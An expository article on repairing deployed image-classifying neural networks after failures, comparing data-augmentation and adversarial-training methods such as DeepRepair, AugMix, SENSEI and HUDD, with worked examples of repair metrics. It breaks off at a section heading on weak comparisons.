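# Data augmentation and adversarial training as repairs for deployed neural networks: limits and costs

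## What does it mean to repair a neural network after release?

A deep neural network is a computer model whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than on rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise images, steer cars, play board games and produce text, and all of them make errors. When an error matters enough, the company responsible for the network has to change the network. This repair usually consists of further training, through either data augmentation or adversarial training. In data augmentation, engineers make new training examples by transforming existing ones, for instance by adding fog to a photograph, and keep the original labels. In adversarial training, they train the network on inputs that an algorithm has altered, often very slightly, to cause the network to make errors.

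### Why there is no faulty line to correct

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A classifier chooses the label with the largest number in the last layer.

The weights start out more or less random. Each training step runs some labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error), and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of the changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that today's general-purpose systems use the same approach with far more data and computing power.

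In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a failure to particular lines of code and rewrite them. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) point out in *DeepRepair* that a neural network has no such lines. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that part of a network's decision logic comes from the training run and the arrangement of the layers. The network can therefore be wrong even when its source code has no faults.

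Correcting the weights by hand is no easier, because changing one weight can affect inputs that nobody meant to touch. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) show this in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* by doubling one weight in a toy network with one input, one output and three ReLU units. The output changes over the range of inputs where that weight was already active, but that range also expands to cover half of the neighbouring one. The toy network has only a few weights, while SqueezeNet, a small image classifier that they also repair, has 727,626.

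Researchers disagree about how well they can read a network's weights. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to explain fully how networks work, has moved towards nearer-term safety work, including tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour. Cammarata is more hopeful and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, diagnosing a failure gets easier, but an engineer would still have to find a change that corrects it without affecting anything else.

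### Why networks fail in use

Training makes a network accurate on data like the training data. A distribution shift is any difference between that data and the data the network receives in use. A frequent cause is corruption, which is natural damage to the input such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Yu and colleagues measured its effect on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One classifier, AllConvNet, got about 93% of the ordinary test images right. Its accuracy was about 43% over the 50,000 images produced by adding Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of every pixel, at five strengths. JPEG compression reduced accuracy only to about 80%, and changes in brightness hardly affected it, so good accuracy under one corruption is weak evidence of good accuracy under another.

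Newer models cope better with noise than those old classifiers, but other distortions still reduce their accuracy. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested current models that answer questions about pictures on 133 kinds and degrees of distortion. Strong noise and compression often did little harm, whereas crude resizing and elastic warping lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. In plain image classification, glass blur still lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, by 9.4%, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, found that 23 open-weight models also lost about 8 to 11 points on corrupted video.

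Networks also fail on undamaged photographs, because no training set covers every odd angle, background or animal. SqueezeNet was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs from nine classes, but only 18.6% accurate when Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on 752 photographs from a collection of images that networks commonly get wrong. It labelled one fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence.

A network can also fail because of a deliberate attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the network err, often through changes too small for a person to notice. Fog on a camera may happen to cause errors, but an attacker searches specifically for changes that cause them.

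### The repair problem

Yu and colleagues give the problem a formal shape. Engineers have the original training data $D^t$, a small repair set $D^c$ of failures collected in use, and a network $\phi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. They want the network to become more accurate on inputs that fail in a similar way to those in $D^c$, including all the ones nobody collected, without losing accuracy on ordinary test data $D^v$. The repair is then a search for weights:

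$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)=T(D^t,\,D^c)}\ J(\phi_\theta(x),\,y)$$

Here $J$ is the loss for an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $T$ is the recipe for drawing examples from the two datasets. The formula selects the weights with the lowest average loss on the examples $T$ supplies. The engineers want the network to succeed on failures they haven't collected and to behave as before elsewhere, but the formula includes neither goal. Both depend on a good choice of $T$. In *DeepRepair*, $T$ copies the look of the failures onto ordinary training images.

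Sotoudeh and Thakur express these goals as four requirements. The repaired network should get every input in the repair set right (efficacy), get similar inputs right (generalization) and behave as before on dissimilar ones (locality), and the repair should not take too long (efficiency). Generalization and locality depend on what counts as "similar", which is fairly clear for foggy images. But they found no common feature that a repair could generalize from in the 752 hard photographs, so they did not test generalization there.

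The simplest recipe is to train only on the collected failures. This tends to overfit, so the network gets the repair set right without improving more broadly. A network with many thousands of weights can fit a small repair set in many different ways, and gradient descent optimises only the loss on that set. This loss does not favour weights that capture how fog changes a picture over weights that exploit accidental features of these particular pictures. It also does not penalise new errors on inputs the network previously got right.

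Yu and colleagues treat this outcome as obvious and do not measure it, but Sotoudeh and Thakur do. Their network for handwritten digits classified 96.5% of clean digits and 19.5% of foggy ones correctly. They took ten digits, generated 1,730 images between the clean and foggy versions of each, and trained the network further until it got all of these images right. Accuracy then rose by only 4.2 points on 10,000 foggy digits outside the repair set and fell by 56 points on clean digits. It fell even though the repair set included some images that the network had classified correctly from the start.

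How much damage overfitting does, however, depends on the settings and on the variety in the repair set. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the network lost 8.3 points on clean digits and gained 27.5 on unseen foggy ones. When the repair started from a hundred digits, the network lost 3.2 points and gained 60. The runs at the two learning rates, each starting from ten digits, both got the whole repair set right, so only separate test data could show which was better.

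### Kinds of repair

Fine-tuning continues training the existing network, usually briefly and with small changes to the weights, as in the digit experiment. Retraining means training again at length, or from scratch, with a changed objective or dataset, typically the original data plus the failures. Including the old examples helps preserve the old abilities, but Sotoudeh and Thakur list several obstacles to retraining. Even SqueezeNet took days or weeks to train on 2021 hardware. The original data may be private or lost, or a privacy law may have forced the company to delete it. A new training run can also change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new failures.

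Several other repairs avoid general training altogether:

- **Editing chosen weights.** An algorithm looks for weights that influence the failures but have little influence on correct answers, and then searches for better values for those weights only.
- **Adding a component.** Engineers attach a small patch that acts on inputs near the known failures. A relative of this approach, *DeepProv* (2025), leaves the weights as they are and adjusts the network's internal signals while it runs.
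- **Filtering inputs.** A check in front of the network blocks suspicious inputs or sends them elsewhere, for example to a person.
- **Rolling back.** The company puts an earlier version back into service. This removes failures that the latest update introduced, along with whatever the update had improved.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) groups 36 published methods by whether they target the whole network, one layer, or single neurons. Methods based on data augmentation belong to the first group because they allow every weight to change.

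### What changes after release

Data augmentation and adversarial training both began as ways to train a network before release. Repair takes place under different circumstances, but the algorithms need not change. Yu and colleagues, for instance, used four existing general augmentation methods as repairs to compare with their own.

Repairing a neural network after release means correcting particular failures from only a few examples. Before release, engineers can prepare for broad classes of problems with as much data as they can generate. In the *DeepRepair* experiments, each repair was based on 1,000 failures, while Gaussian noise alone had caused 28,218 in AllConvNet.

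People have also grown used to the network as it is. You and colleagues give the example of doctors who know from experience when to distrust a diagnostic system. If an update brings new errors where the old version was reliable, that experience misleads them, even if the new version is more accurate overall. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe the same pressure on a supplier, the technology company Fujitsu. Many of its customers are not computing experts and may expect a fix to break nothing, as they would with ordinary software. The Fujitsu team distinguishes a weaker demand, that overall accuracy must not fall, from a stronger one, that no input the network handled correctly before may now go wrong. Nobody can readily promise the stronger one for unseen inputs, because a repair can only work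 with known data. When the team insisted on it for both training and test data, they could correct almost no failures, in some cases one or zero.

Engineers also have little time, because the network keeps failing while they work unless the company withdraws it. Attackers can study a public product for as long as they like, and they may not even need access to the network's weights. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that altered images made with publicly available models also fool closed commercial systems.

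### Measuring a repair

Suppose a classifier labels ten test images. The table shows its labels before the repair, after the repair, and after the repair when an attacker has altered each image.

| Images | Before repair | After repair | After repair, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2, 3, 4 | right | right | right |
| 5, 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7, 8 | wrong | right | right |
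| 9 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets right. Here it rises from 60% to 80%.

The repair rate is the share of test inputs the network got wrong before the repair that it gets right afterwards. The network got four images wrong, and the repair corrected three of them (7, 8 and 9), so the repair rate is 75%.

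The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that the model classified correctly before the repair and gets wrong after it. Only image 1 changed in this way, so the rate is 10%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined this measure for classifier upgrades, where a better average can hide new errors. The change in clean accuracy equals the repair rate times the old error rate, minus the negative flip rate, or 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2. If three images had gone from right to wrong instead of one, clean accuracy would have stayed at 60%, even though six of the ten answers had changed.

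A paper may not calculate its repair rate with the denominator it states. The formula given by You and colleagues divides by all test inputs, but they report a repair rate of over 70% for a digit classifier that had erred on only 2.1% of its inputs. A rate that high is possible only as a share of the earlier errors.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still gets right under a specified attack. In the table it is 5 in 10, or 50%. The attack success rate measures how often the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, and studies also differ in how they calculate it. The attack did this to three images, which is 30% of all ten but 37.5% of the eight that the network got right without the attack. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the name and strength of the attack. It also needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because networks often gain one by losing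 some of the other. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust classifiers in each track scored 4.6 to 15.1 points lower on unaltered images than the median ordinary classifier.

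## How does data augmentation turn a few failures into a repair?

In data augmentation, the recipe $T$ from the repair formula produces transformed copies of labelled images, so nobody has to label the copies. Methods differ in how much the repair set influences the transformations. Generic methods use the same transformations whatever the failures look like, others tune the transformations to the failures or copy their appearance, and some recent ones generate new images to fit a description of the failures. In all of them, the label must still be correct after the change, or the network learns an error.

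### Generic augmentation

Training on photographs normally includes random left-right flips and crops, which change a picture but usually not its subject. Two stronger methods combine pairs of images. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and MixUp blends two pictures pixel by pixel. MixUp also blends the labels in the same proportions, so a mix of 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat". The mixed label is wrong if the blend resembles a real picture of a third class, a problem called manifold intrusion.

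Networks tend to memorise the particular damage in their training data. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur can still fail on another. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by combining several altered versions of the same image to add variety.

AugMix passes an image through three separate chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. It then takes a randomly weighted average of the three results and blends it with the original image, again in random proportions. Averaging short chains adds variety while keeping the picture close to the original, whereas a single long chain would soon make it unrecognisable.

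The program does this twice for each image. Let $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two augmented versions, and let $y$ be the correct label. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. It compares each prediction with their average, $M = (p + p_1 + p_2)/3$:

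$$\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]$ is the sum of $p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$ over all classes $c$. It is zero when the two predictions are equal and grows as they differ more.

Suppose there are only two classes, dog and cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the two versions. The average is 0.6 and the divergence is about 0.14. The divergence would be zero if the network gave 0.9 all three times, but also if it gave 0.1 all three times, so only the cross-entropy term favours the correct answer.

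The label $y$ appears only in the first term, which concerns the original image. An operation that ruins an image therefore doesn't directly attach a wrong label to it, but training still pushes the network towards giving the ruined image the same answer as the original.

To use AugMix as a repair, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on the original training data plus the collected failures, applying AugMix to the images. The failures added training examples but did not affect which operations AugMix used. Hendrycks and colleagues had left out operations such as blurring, adding noise and changing the contrast so that they could test the network on damage that was not in its training data. An engineer who has collected failures on foggy images already knows something about the damage, but AugMix does not use that knowledge.

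### Searching for the worst variant

Random operations also produce many variants that the network already handles well. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called SENSEI that looks for the natural variant of each training image on which the network currently does worst. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

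where $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$ to an image $x$ from the training data $D$. The inner maximum picks the change with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. Adversarial training has the same objective, with an attacker's changes in place of natural ones.

Adversarial training usually finds a harmful change to an image by following the gradient of the loss. This works poorly for rotations and shifts because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the image moves. In one example, rotating a road sign by one degree changed a network's answer. SENSEI therefore uses a genetic search, which improves a group of candidate changes. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as a rotation of 1 degree, a shift of 2 pixels and a slant of −0.15. The program makes new candidates by changing one setting at random or by joining the beginning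 of one list to the end of another.

SENSEI applies each candidate to the original image and computes the network's loss on the result. The variant with the highest loss replaces the image in the next round of training, and the best candidates become the starting point for the next search. The search therefore adapts to the network as it changes. In the ordinary retraining that Gao and colleagues used for comparison, the extra examples stayed fixed once chosen.

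A faster version, SENSEI-SA, skips augmenting images that the network already handles robustly. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it and its variants correctly, or alternatively if the loss stays below a threshold. If an image later fails this check, the program starts augmenting it.

A search for the worst variant is likely to find variants that no longer match their label, so SENSEI needs limits. Gao and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 10% of the image size, with similar limits for slant, zoom, brightness and contrast. They did not use the brightness and contrast changes on photographs of faces, which are sensitive to changes in colour. Fixed limits are a rough safeguard because the same change can make the label wrong for one class but not another. A 30-degree rotation that leaves a frog recognisable may make an arrow on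 a road sign look more like a different arrow.

SENSEI was a tool for a network's first training, though Yu and colleagues later tried it as a repair. It concentrates on images that are hard for the network, but it doesn't use the appearance of the failures to guide its search. It cannot produce fog unless someone has put fog on its list of operations.

### Tuning the operations to the failures

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, use the failures to set how strongly each operation counts. Their method, FSGMix, takes one failure $I^j$ with the correct label $y^j$, applies every operation $O_i$ to it and blends the results with weights $w_i$. It leaves the network $f_\theta$ unchanged and uses gradient descent to find blending weights with which the network gets the failure right:

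$$\arg\min_{w}\ J\Big(f_\theta\Big(\sum_i w_i\,O_i(I^j)\Big),\ y^j\Big)$$

Each failure yields one list of weights. The program fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists. This probability distribution can have several peaks and can capture which operations tend to go together. For every image in the training data and the repair set, the program draws two new lists from the mixture and uses them to make two augmented versions of the image. It then fine-tunes the network with AugMix's loss.

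The reasoning behind the first step is not entirely convincing. The weights turn a failure into something the network can classify, so they are a way of undoing the damage. Applying them to a clean image won't necessarily reproduce the damage, and Ren and colleagues offer only an intuition for why it should help. Their experiment also favoured the method, because they made the failures by degrading test images with random blends of the same seven operations that FSGMix could use: stretching the contrast, rotating, inverting the bright pixels, and four combinations of these. Real fog or a dirty lens may not correspond to any blend of them.

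### Copying the look of the failures

DeepRepair, the method of Yu and colleagues, copies the damage from the images the network got wrong. Suppose a network fails on foggy pictures and its training data include a clear photograph of a dog.

The program first sorts the failures into clusters with the k-means algorithm. This algorithm assigns every image to the nearest of $N$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until the clusters settle. Yu and colleagues used 1,000 failures and five clusters. The program then draws a failure to serve as the reference for the dog photograph. The formula for the probability of drawing failure $j$ from cluster $i$ is

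$$P^i_j = \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{d^i_j}{\sum_k d^i_k}\right)$$

where $d^i_j$ is the distance of the failure from the centre of its cluster and the sum runs over all failures in that cluster. Failures near the centre should be typical of their cluster, so they get a higher probability.

This preference is tiny. In a cluster of 200 failures, one at the centre gets a value of $1/N$, and one at twice the average distance gets $0.99/N$. The cluster's values add up to $199/N$, so the program has to rescale them to use them as probabilities. Clustering can still matter if the program picks a cluster first and then an image, because a small group of unusual failures then supplies as many references as a large group. When Yu and colleagues compared the method with uniform sampling, most results were within about three points of each other, but clustering was about 18 points better in two of the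 45 cases.

Next, a style-transfer program gives the dog photograph the colours and haze of the reference. The program then applies up to two ordinary operations from a list of nine, such as a rotation or a slant. It makes three such chains, averages their results and blends the average with the clear photograph, as in AugMix. A second run produces another altered version. The network then trains with AugMix's loss, which rewards it for labelling the clear photograph "dog" and for giving the same label to the two altered versions.

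To avoid overfitting to the failures, Yu and colleagues let a chain begin with either an ordinary operation or style transfer. The first operation comes from a list of 14, which has the nine ordinary operations and one style operation for each of the five clusters. If all 14 are equally likely, about 36% of the chains copy a failure's style, and about 27% of the augmented images contain no copied style.

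The label "dog" comes from the clear photograph. The published algorithm takes only style from the failures and never uses them as training images, so training doesn't use their labels. Engineers need those labels only to recognise the failures.

Yu and colleagues call the training fine-tuning, but they used a fairly high learning rate of 0.1 and allowed up to 500 passes through the training data. They stopped early if the validation loss did not fall for ten passes.

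The method's style transfer, which comes from *Photorealistic Style Transfer via Wavelet Transforms* (Yoo, Uh and colleagues, 2019), determines what the method can copy. The program runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and changes the network's internal signals for the first picture so that the correlations among them match those for the second. A decoder turns the changed signals back into a picture. To keep the result realistic, the program separates smooth surfaces from edges, and in their experiments Yoo and colleagues restyled only the smooth part.

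DeepRepair therefore assumes that the failure comes from colour, tone or texture and that the shapes of objects are intact. This assumption fits fog and brightness changes better than blur and warping, which alter the edges that the style transfer is supposed to preserve. Yet Yu and colleagues report large improvements on blurred images too, so some of the benefit may come from added variety rather than copying the style accurately. For failures like the fox squirrel that SqueezeNet misclassified as a sea lion, there may be no common style to copy.

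You et al. cite both FSGMix and DeepRepair as methods that used part of the test data for the repair or evaluated on test data where they should have used validation data. In the *DeepRepair* experiments, the failures were copies of test photographs corrupted at five strengths, so the same photograph could supply a failure at one strength and a test image at another. DeepRepair probably gains less from this overlap than methods that train on the failures directly, since it uses only the failures' style.

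### Choosing which new images to label

Transforming old images cannot supply every situation missing from the training data. A deployed network receives plenty of new images, but people have to label them, so it helps to choose the useful ones. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this, HUDD, developed with the car-parts supplier IEE. One of IEE's systems uses pictures of a driver's eyes to sort the direction of gaze into eight classes, such as "top left" and "bottom centre".

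HUDD starts with the test images that the network gets wrong. For each image, it works backwards from the output to calculate how much every unit contributed to it. The contributions in one layer form a heatmap, and the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. A clustering algorithm starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. HUDD repeats this for different layers and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Because it compares heatmaps instead of pixels, it can group two images with different backgrounds, as long as the network went wrong on them in a similar way.

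Engineers can inspect the clusters for the causes of the errors. In the gaze experiment, some clusters contained eyes with barely visible pupils, and others contained eyes looking close to the border between two directions. One cluster contained eyes looking at the middle, which none of the eight labels covered. Further training with the same labels could not fix those errors, so the engineers would first have to add a ninth class.

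A transformation can be safe for one task and wrong for another. A left-right flip doesn't change the correct label for a photograph of a dog, but in the gaze system it turns a "top left" gaze into a "top right" one. The simulator that produced many of the eye images labels a gaze "top centre" between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees, so a very small eye movement near either limit can also change the correct label.

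To collect material for the repair, HUDD compares a large set of new images with the known failures. From the images closest to cluster $C_i$, it selects at most

$$U_i = (n \cdot s)\,(1 - a)\,\frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

images, where $n$ is the number of test images, $a$ the accuracy on them, $|C_i|/|C|$ the cluster's share of all failures and $s$ a factor that depends on the budget for labelling. Fahmy and colleagues set $s$ to 0.3. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 90% and a cluster that holds a fifth of the failures, HUDD selects 60 images. The formula assumes that the network fails on the new images as often as on the test images and for the same reasons. A distribution shift since the test would upset both assumptions.

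People then label the selected images where necessary. HUDD duplicates images at random until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure count as much as common ones. The duplicates add no new information about the rare causes. Training then continues from the network's existing weights on these images and the original training data.

Comparing heatmaps in HUDD can become slow when layers have thousands of units and there are hundreds of failures. HUDD also needs access to the network's internals, which a company may not have if it bought the network. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) therefore proposes clustering features extracted from the images instead.

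*HybridRepair* (Li, Chen and Xu, 2022) reduces the labelling further. People label only some of the images in each region of the data where the network tends to fail, and the program copies their labels to neighbouring images. It also uses semi-supervised learning, which means training on labelled and unlabelled data together, but only with selected unlabelled images, because distribution shift can impair this kind of learning. Copying labels can introduce errors. Neighbouring images usually belong to the same class, but this is less certain near the border between two classes, where a network is also more likely to fail.

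### Generating new images

If the necessary pictures are too rare to collect, engineers can generate them. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Each picture's label comes from the request, so the label is correct only if the picture matches the request. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeFix* that standard diffusion models often produced a darker-skinned man with black hair when asked for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair.

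SafeFix looks for groups that are rare in the data and on which the network does unusually badly. Suppose 3% of the people in a dataset have red hair, and the network is correct on 60% of them, compared with 85% of people overall. SafeFix would then select red-haired people as a group that needs repair. If the network did well on the group, SafeFix would not select it, however rare it was.

SafeFix gets more pictures of such a group by editing real training images. It uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an addition that makes the generated picture follow the structure of an existing one. It might turn a photograph of a happy, black-haired person without lipstick into a picture of a sad, red-haired person without lipstick. The label "not wearing lipstick" stays the same, and the rest of the picture should too.

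Xu and colleagues found that some edits still failed, so they added a check by vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The program keeps a generated picture only if the models answer that every changed attribute is present and that the original label still applies. The network then trains on the original data plus the accepted pictures.

This check is only as reliable as the vision-language model that performs it. If that model also misjudges lipstick on red-haired people, wrong labels will get through for the group the engineers want to help. If it judges lipstick well in that group, it could label real photographs directly, where enough of them exist.

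*DILLEMA* (2025) combines a language model with a diffusion model to make new test images and adds them to the training data. Engineers who do this need fresh images to measure the repair, because the network has trained on the first set.

Simulators are another source of labels. A simulator generates the scene, so it can label every part automatically, but its images often look artificial. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make simulated images more realistic for a network that analyses images of Mars. GANs are image generators trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish their output from real images. Pix2PixHD, one of the GANs used, needs labelled data to train, but CycleGAN can be used when the real photographs are unlabelled. However, CycleGAN's images are not guaranteed to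 match the simulator's labels, since it could make a patch labelled "sand" look like rock without changing the label.

Even correctly labelled pictures may be of little use if they are too much alike. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training pictures for 200 classes with 13 open text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. They trained classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts gave only the class name, classifiers trained on pictures from the newer models tended to do worse, even though those models follow prompts better and their pictures look more impressive.

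Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this partly to poorer fine texture and partly to a lack of variety. They measured variety by coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image close by. The newer models mostly produced a narrow range of attractive pictures, which left much of the variety in real images uncovered.

Generating pictures from detailed captions of real photographs produced better classifiers, although the pictures became even more concentrated. Adamkiewicz and colleagues consider such captions impractical, since people who rely entirely on generated data usually have no real photographs to describe. Engineers repairing a network often have them, in the original training data and in the failures. They can also mix generated pictures with real ones, as SafeFix does. This may limit the harm, but the experiment did not test such mixtures.

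## How many failures does augmentation-based repair fix, and do unseen ones improve too?

Published repair rates for augmentation range from about 1% to 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the kind of failure and in how researchers tested the repair. When every failure came from one kind of artificial damage, DeepRepair corrected, on average, more than half of the failures it had not seen. You et al. tested repairs on ordinary misclassifications, which need not share a cause. The methods that fine-tune or retrain the whole network corrected about 15% of them, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

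### DeepRepair on fifteen corruptions

Yu and colleagues trained three classifiers on the undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs: AllConvNet, DenseNet and WideResNet, from weakest to strongest. They then applied fifteen corruptions to the 10,000 test photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, and snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, warping, pixelation and JPEG compression. They used five strengths of each, producing 50,000 images per corruption. For each network and corruption, they randomly selected 1,000 failures for the repair and kept the rest for testing. This left between 3,614 test failures (AllConvNet under changed brightness) and 27,218 (AllConvNet under Gaussian noise).

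Each method made 45 repairs, one for each combination of network and corruption. All the test images were earlier failures, so accuracy on them is the repair rate. A network left unchanged by repair would score zero.

The DeepRepair paper compares its method with AugMix, MixUp, CutMix, FSGMix, SENSEI and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each picture. All six also used the 1,000 collected failures. The table gives the average repair rates of the four most relevant methods over the fifteen corruptions, calculated from the published results.

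| Method | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRepair | 55% | 64% | 70% |
| AugMix | 39% | 57% | 69% (without snow and zoom blur) |
| FSGMix | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| SENSEI | 14% | 15% | 11% |

Given 1,000 of AllConvNet's noise failures, DeepRepair corrected about 15,000 of the remaining 27,218. The share of failures it corrected ranged from 35%, for changed contrast on the same network, to 80%, for zoom blur on WideResNet.

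But DeepRepair's lead over AugMix shrinks as the network gets stronger, from 17 points to 7 to nothing. On WideResNet, AugMix did better on at least eight of the fifteen corruptions, usually by a small margin. Its biggest lead was 5.2 points, on contrast, and DeepRepair's was 5.0, on fog. Without snow and zoom blur, both methods average 68.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that AugMix suits elaborately designed networks, while their own method works consistently on all three networks. An engineer with a strong network could reasonably try AugMix first, since it doesn't need a style-transfer program or clusters of failures.

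The other competing methods scored oddly low. FSGMix and SENSEI averaged 11 to 15%, while random guessing among ten classes would get about 10% of the images right. The repaired networks may not have been guessing, because a network that had barely changed would also score low, but scores this low raise the question of whether the competing methods were run with suitable settings.

Yu and colleagues also tested the repaired networks on undamaged photographs. Accuracy rose for DenseNet and WideResNet and did not fall for the third network. The rise is good for users, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret because it suggests that the original networks could still have improved with better training of any kind.

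The last experiment took the versions of AllConvNet repaired for one corruption and tested them on failures caused by the others. Accuracy improved there too, by similar amounts, and by more than with any rival method. For example, a network repaired with foggy failures also got better at handling noise. This is a strange result for a method designed to copy the look of particular failures. Together with AugMix's results on WideResNet, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the varied images and the loss rewarding consistent answers, which both methods use.

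### When the damage is of a new kind

Other experiments have found much less transfer. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks became better than people at recognising objects under the exact distortion they had trained on, but remained very poor under others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise, or vice versa, although the two look fairly similar to people.

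Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white and leaves their neighbours intact, so a network can cope by ignoring isolated extremes. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, so the network has no intact neighbours to rely on. Training on one kind of noise therefore doesn't necessarily teach a network the calculation it needs to handle the other.

How can this be squared with DeepRepair, where repairs did carry over? Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer a partial answer in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They described each transformation of an image by the average change it causes in the internal signals of a trained network. For a set of augmentations $A$ and a corruption $c$, they then measured the distance

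$$d(A,c) = \min_{a \in A}\ \lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \rVert$$

where $f(a)$ describes one augmentation drawn from the set and $\bar f(c)$ is the average description of the corruption. Because of the minimum, a broad set counts as close if even one of its members resembles the corruption. It need not resemble the corruption on average.

The trained network tended to do better on a corruption when this distance was smaller. Mintun and colleagues then chose new corruptions unlike the standard ones, and several well-known augmentation methods did clearly worse on them. The methods had improved robustness to corruptions like those in a familiar benchmark much more than robustness to image damage in general.

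The fifteen corruptions in the *DeepRepair* experiments are that same familiar set. A repair for fog that also helps with frost has generalized within the set, and a varied mix of augmentations may well resemble many of the corruptions in it. The experiments don't show how a repaired network would handle a cracked lens or a failing sensor. All fifteen corruptions are also simulated in software and applied to small, tidy photographs.

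Yue (2023), in *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, tried the same idea on object detection, a harder task because the network must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it as well as name it. In a pilot experiment, Yue used a simplified version of DeepRepair to restyle training pictures to look like the failures. This did not beat plain fine-tuning, despite using about thirty times as much processor time. Yue also trained a detector on pictures damaged by the real corruption program instead of by style transfer. The two detectors did about equally well on clean pictures, but the one trained on the real corruption was far better on the failures.

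That gap is good evidence that style transfer copies the damage imperfectly. The simplified method did especially well on changed contrast, as one would expect of a program that copies colour and tone. Yue tested only this simplified version, so the full method might perform differently on detectors. MixUp, one of the generic methods, made detectors worse than plain fine-tuning did.

Large pretrained vision models learn from enormous collections of web images, which already include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LAION-C* that most of the standard corruptions are no longer new to these models, and that high scores on them may only reflect earlier exposure. They designed six distortions that web images are unlikely to contain. These were hard for current models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o. Yet the best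 models matched or beat the best human observers on them, whereas people had done better in earlier comparisons of this kind.

Pretraining widens the range of distortions a model can handle, and the best models also handle some that are new to them. Models still have weak spots, but different ones. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, noise did little harm to current models, while crude resizing and warping did a lot. Neither study repaired a model for one distortion and then tested it on another, as Geirhos and colleagues did, so it remains uncertain whether repairs to large pretrained models carry over to other distortions better than repairs to small ones. There is some reason to expect that they do, because a model trained on broader data starts out closer to more kinds of distortion.

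### Weak comparisons and leaked test data

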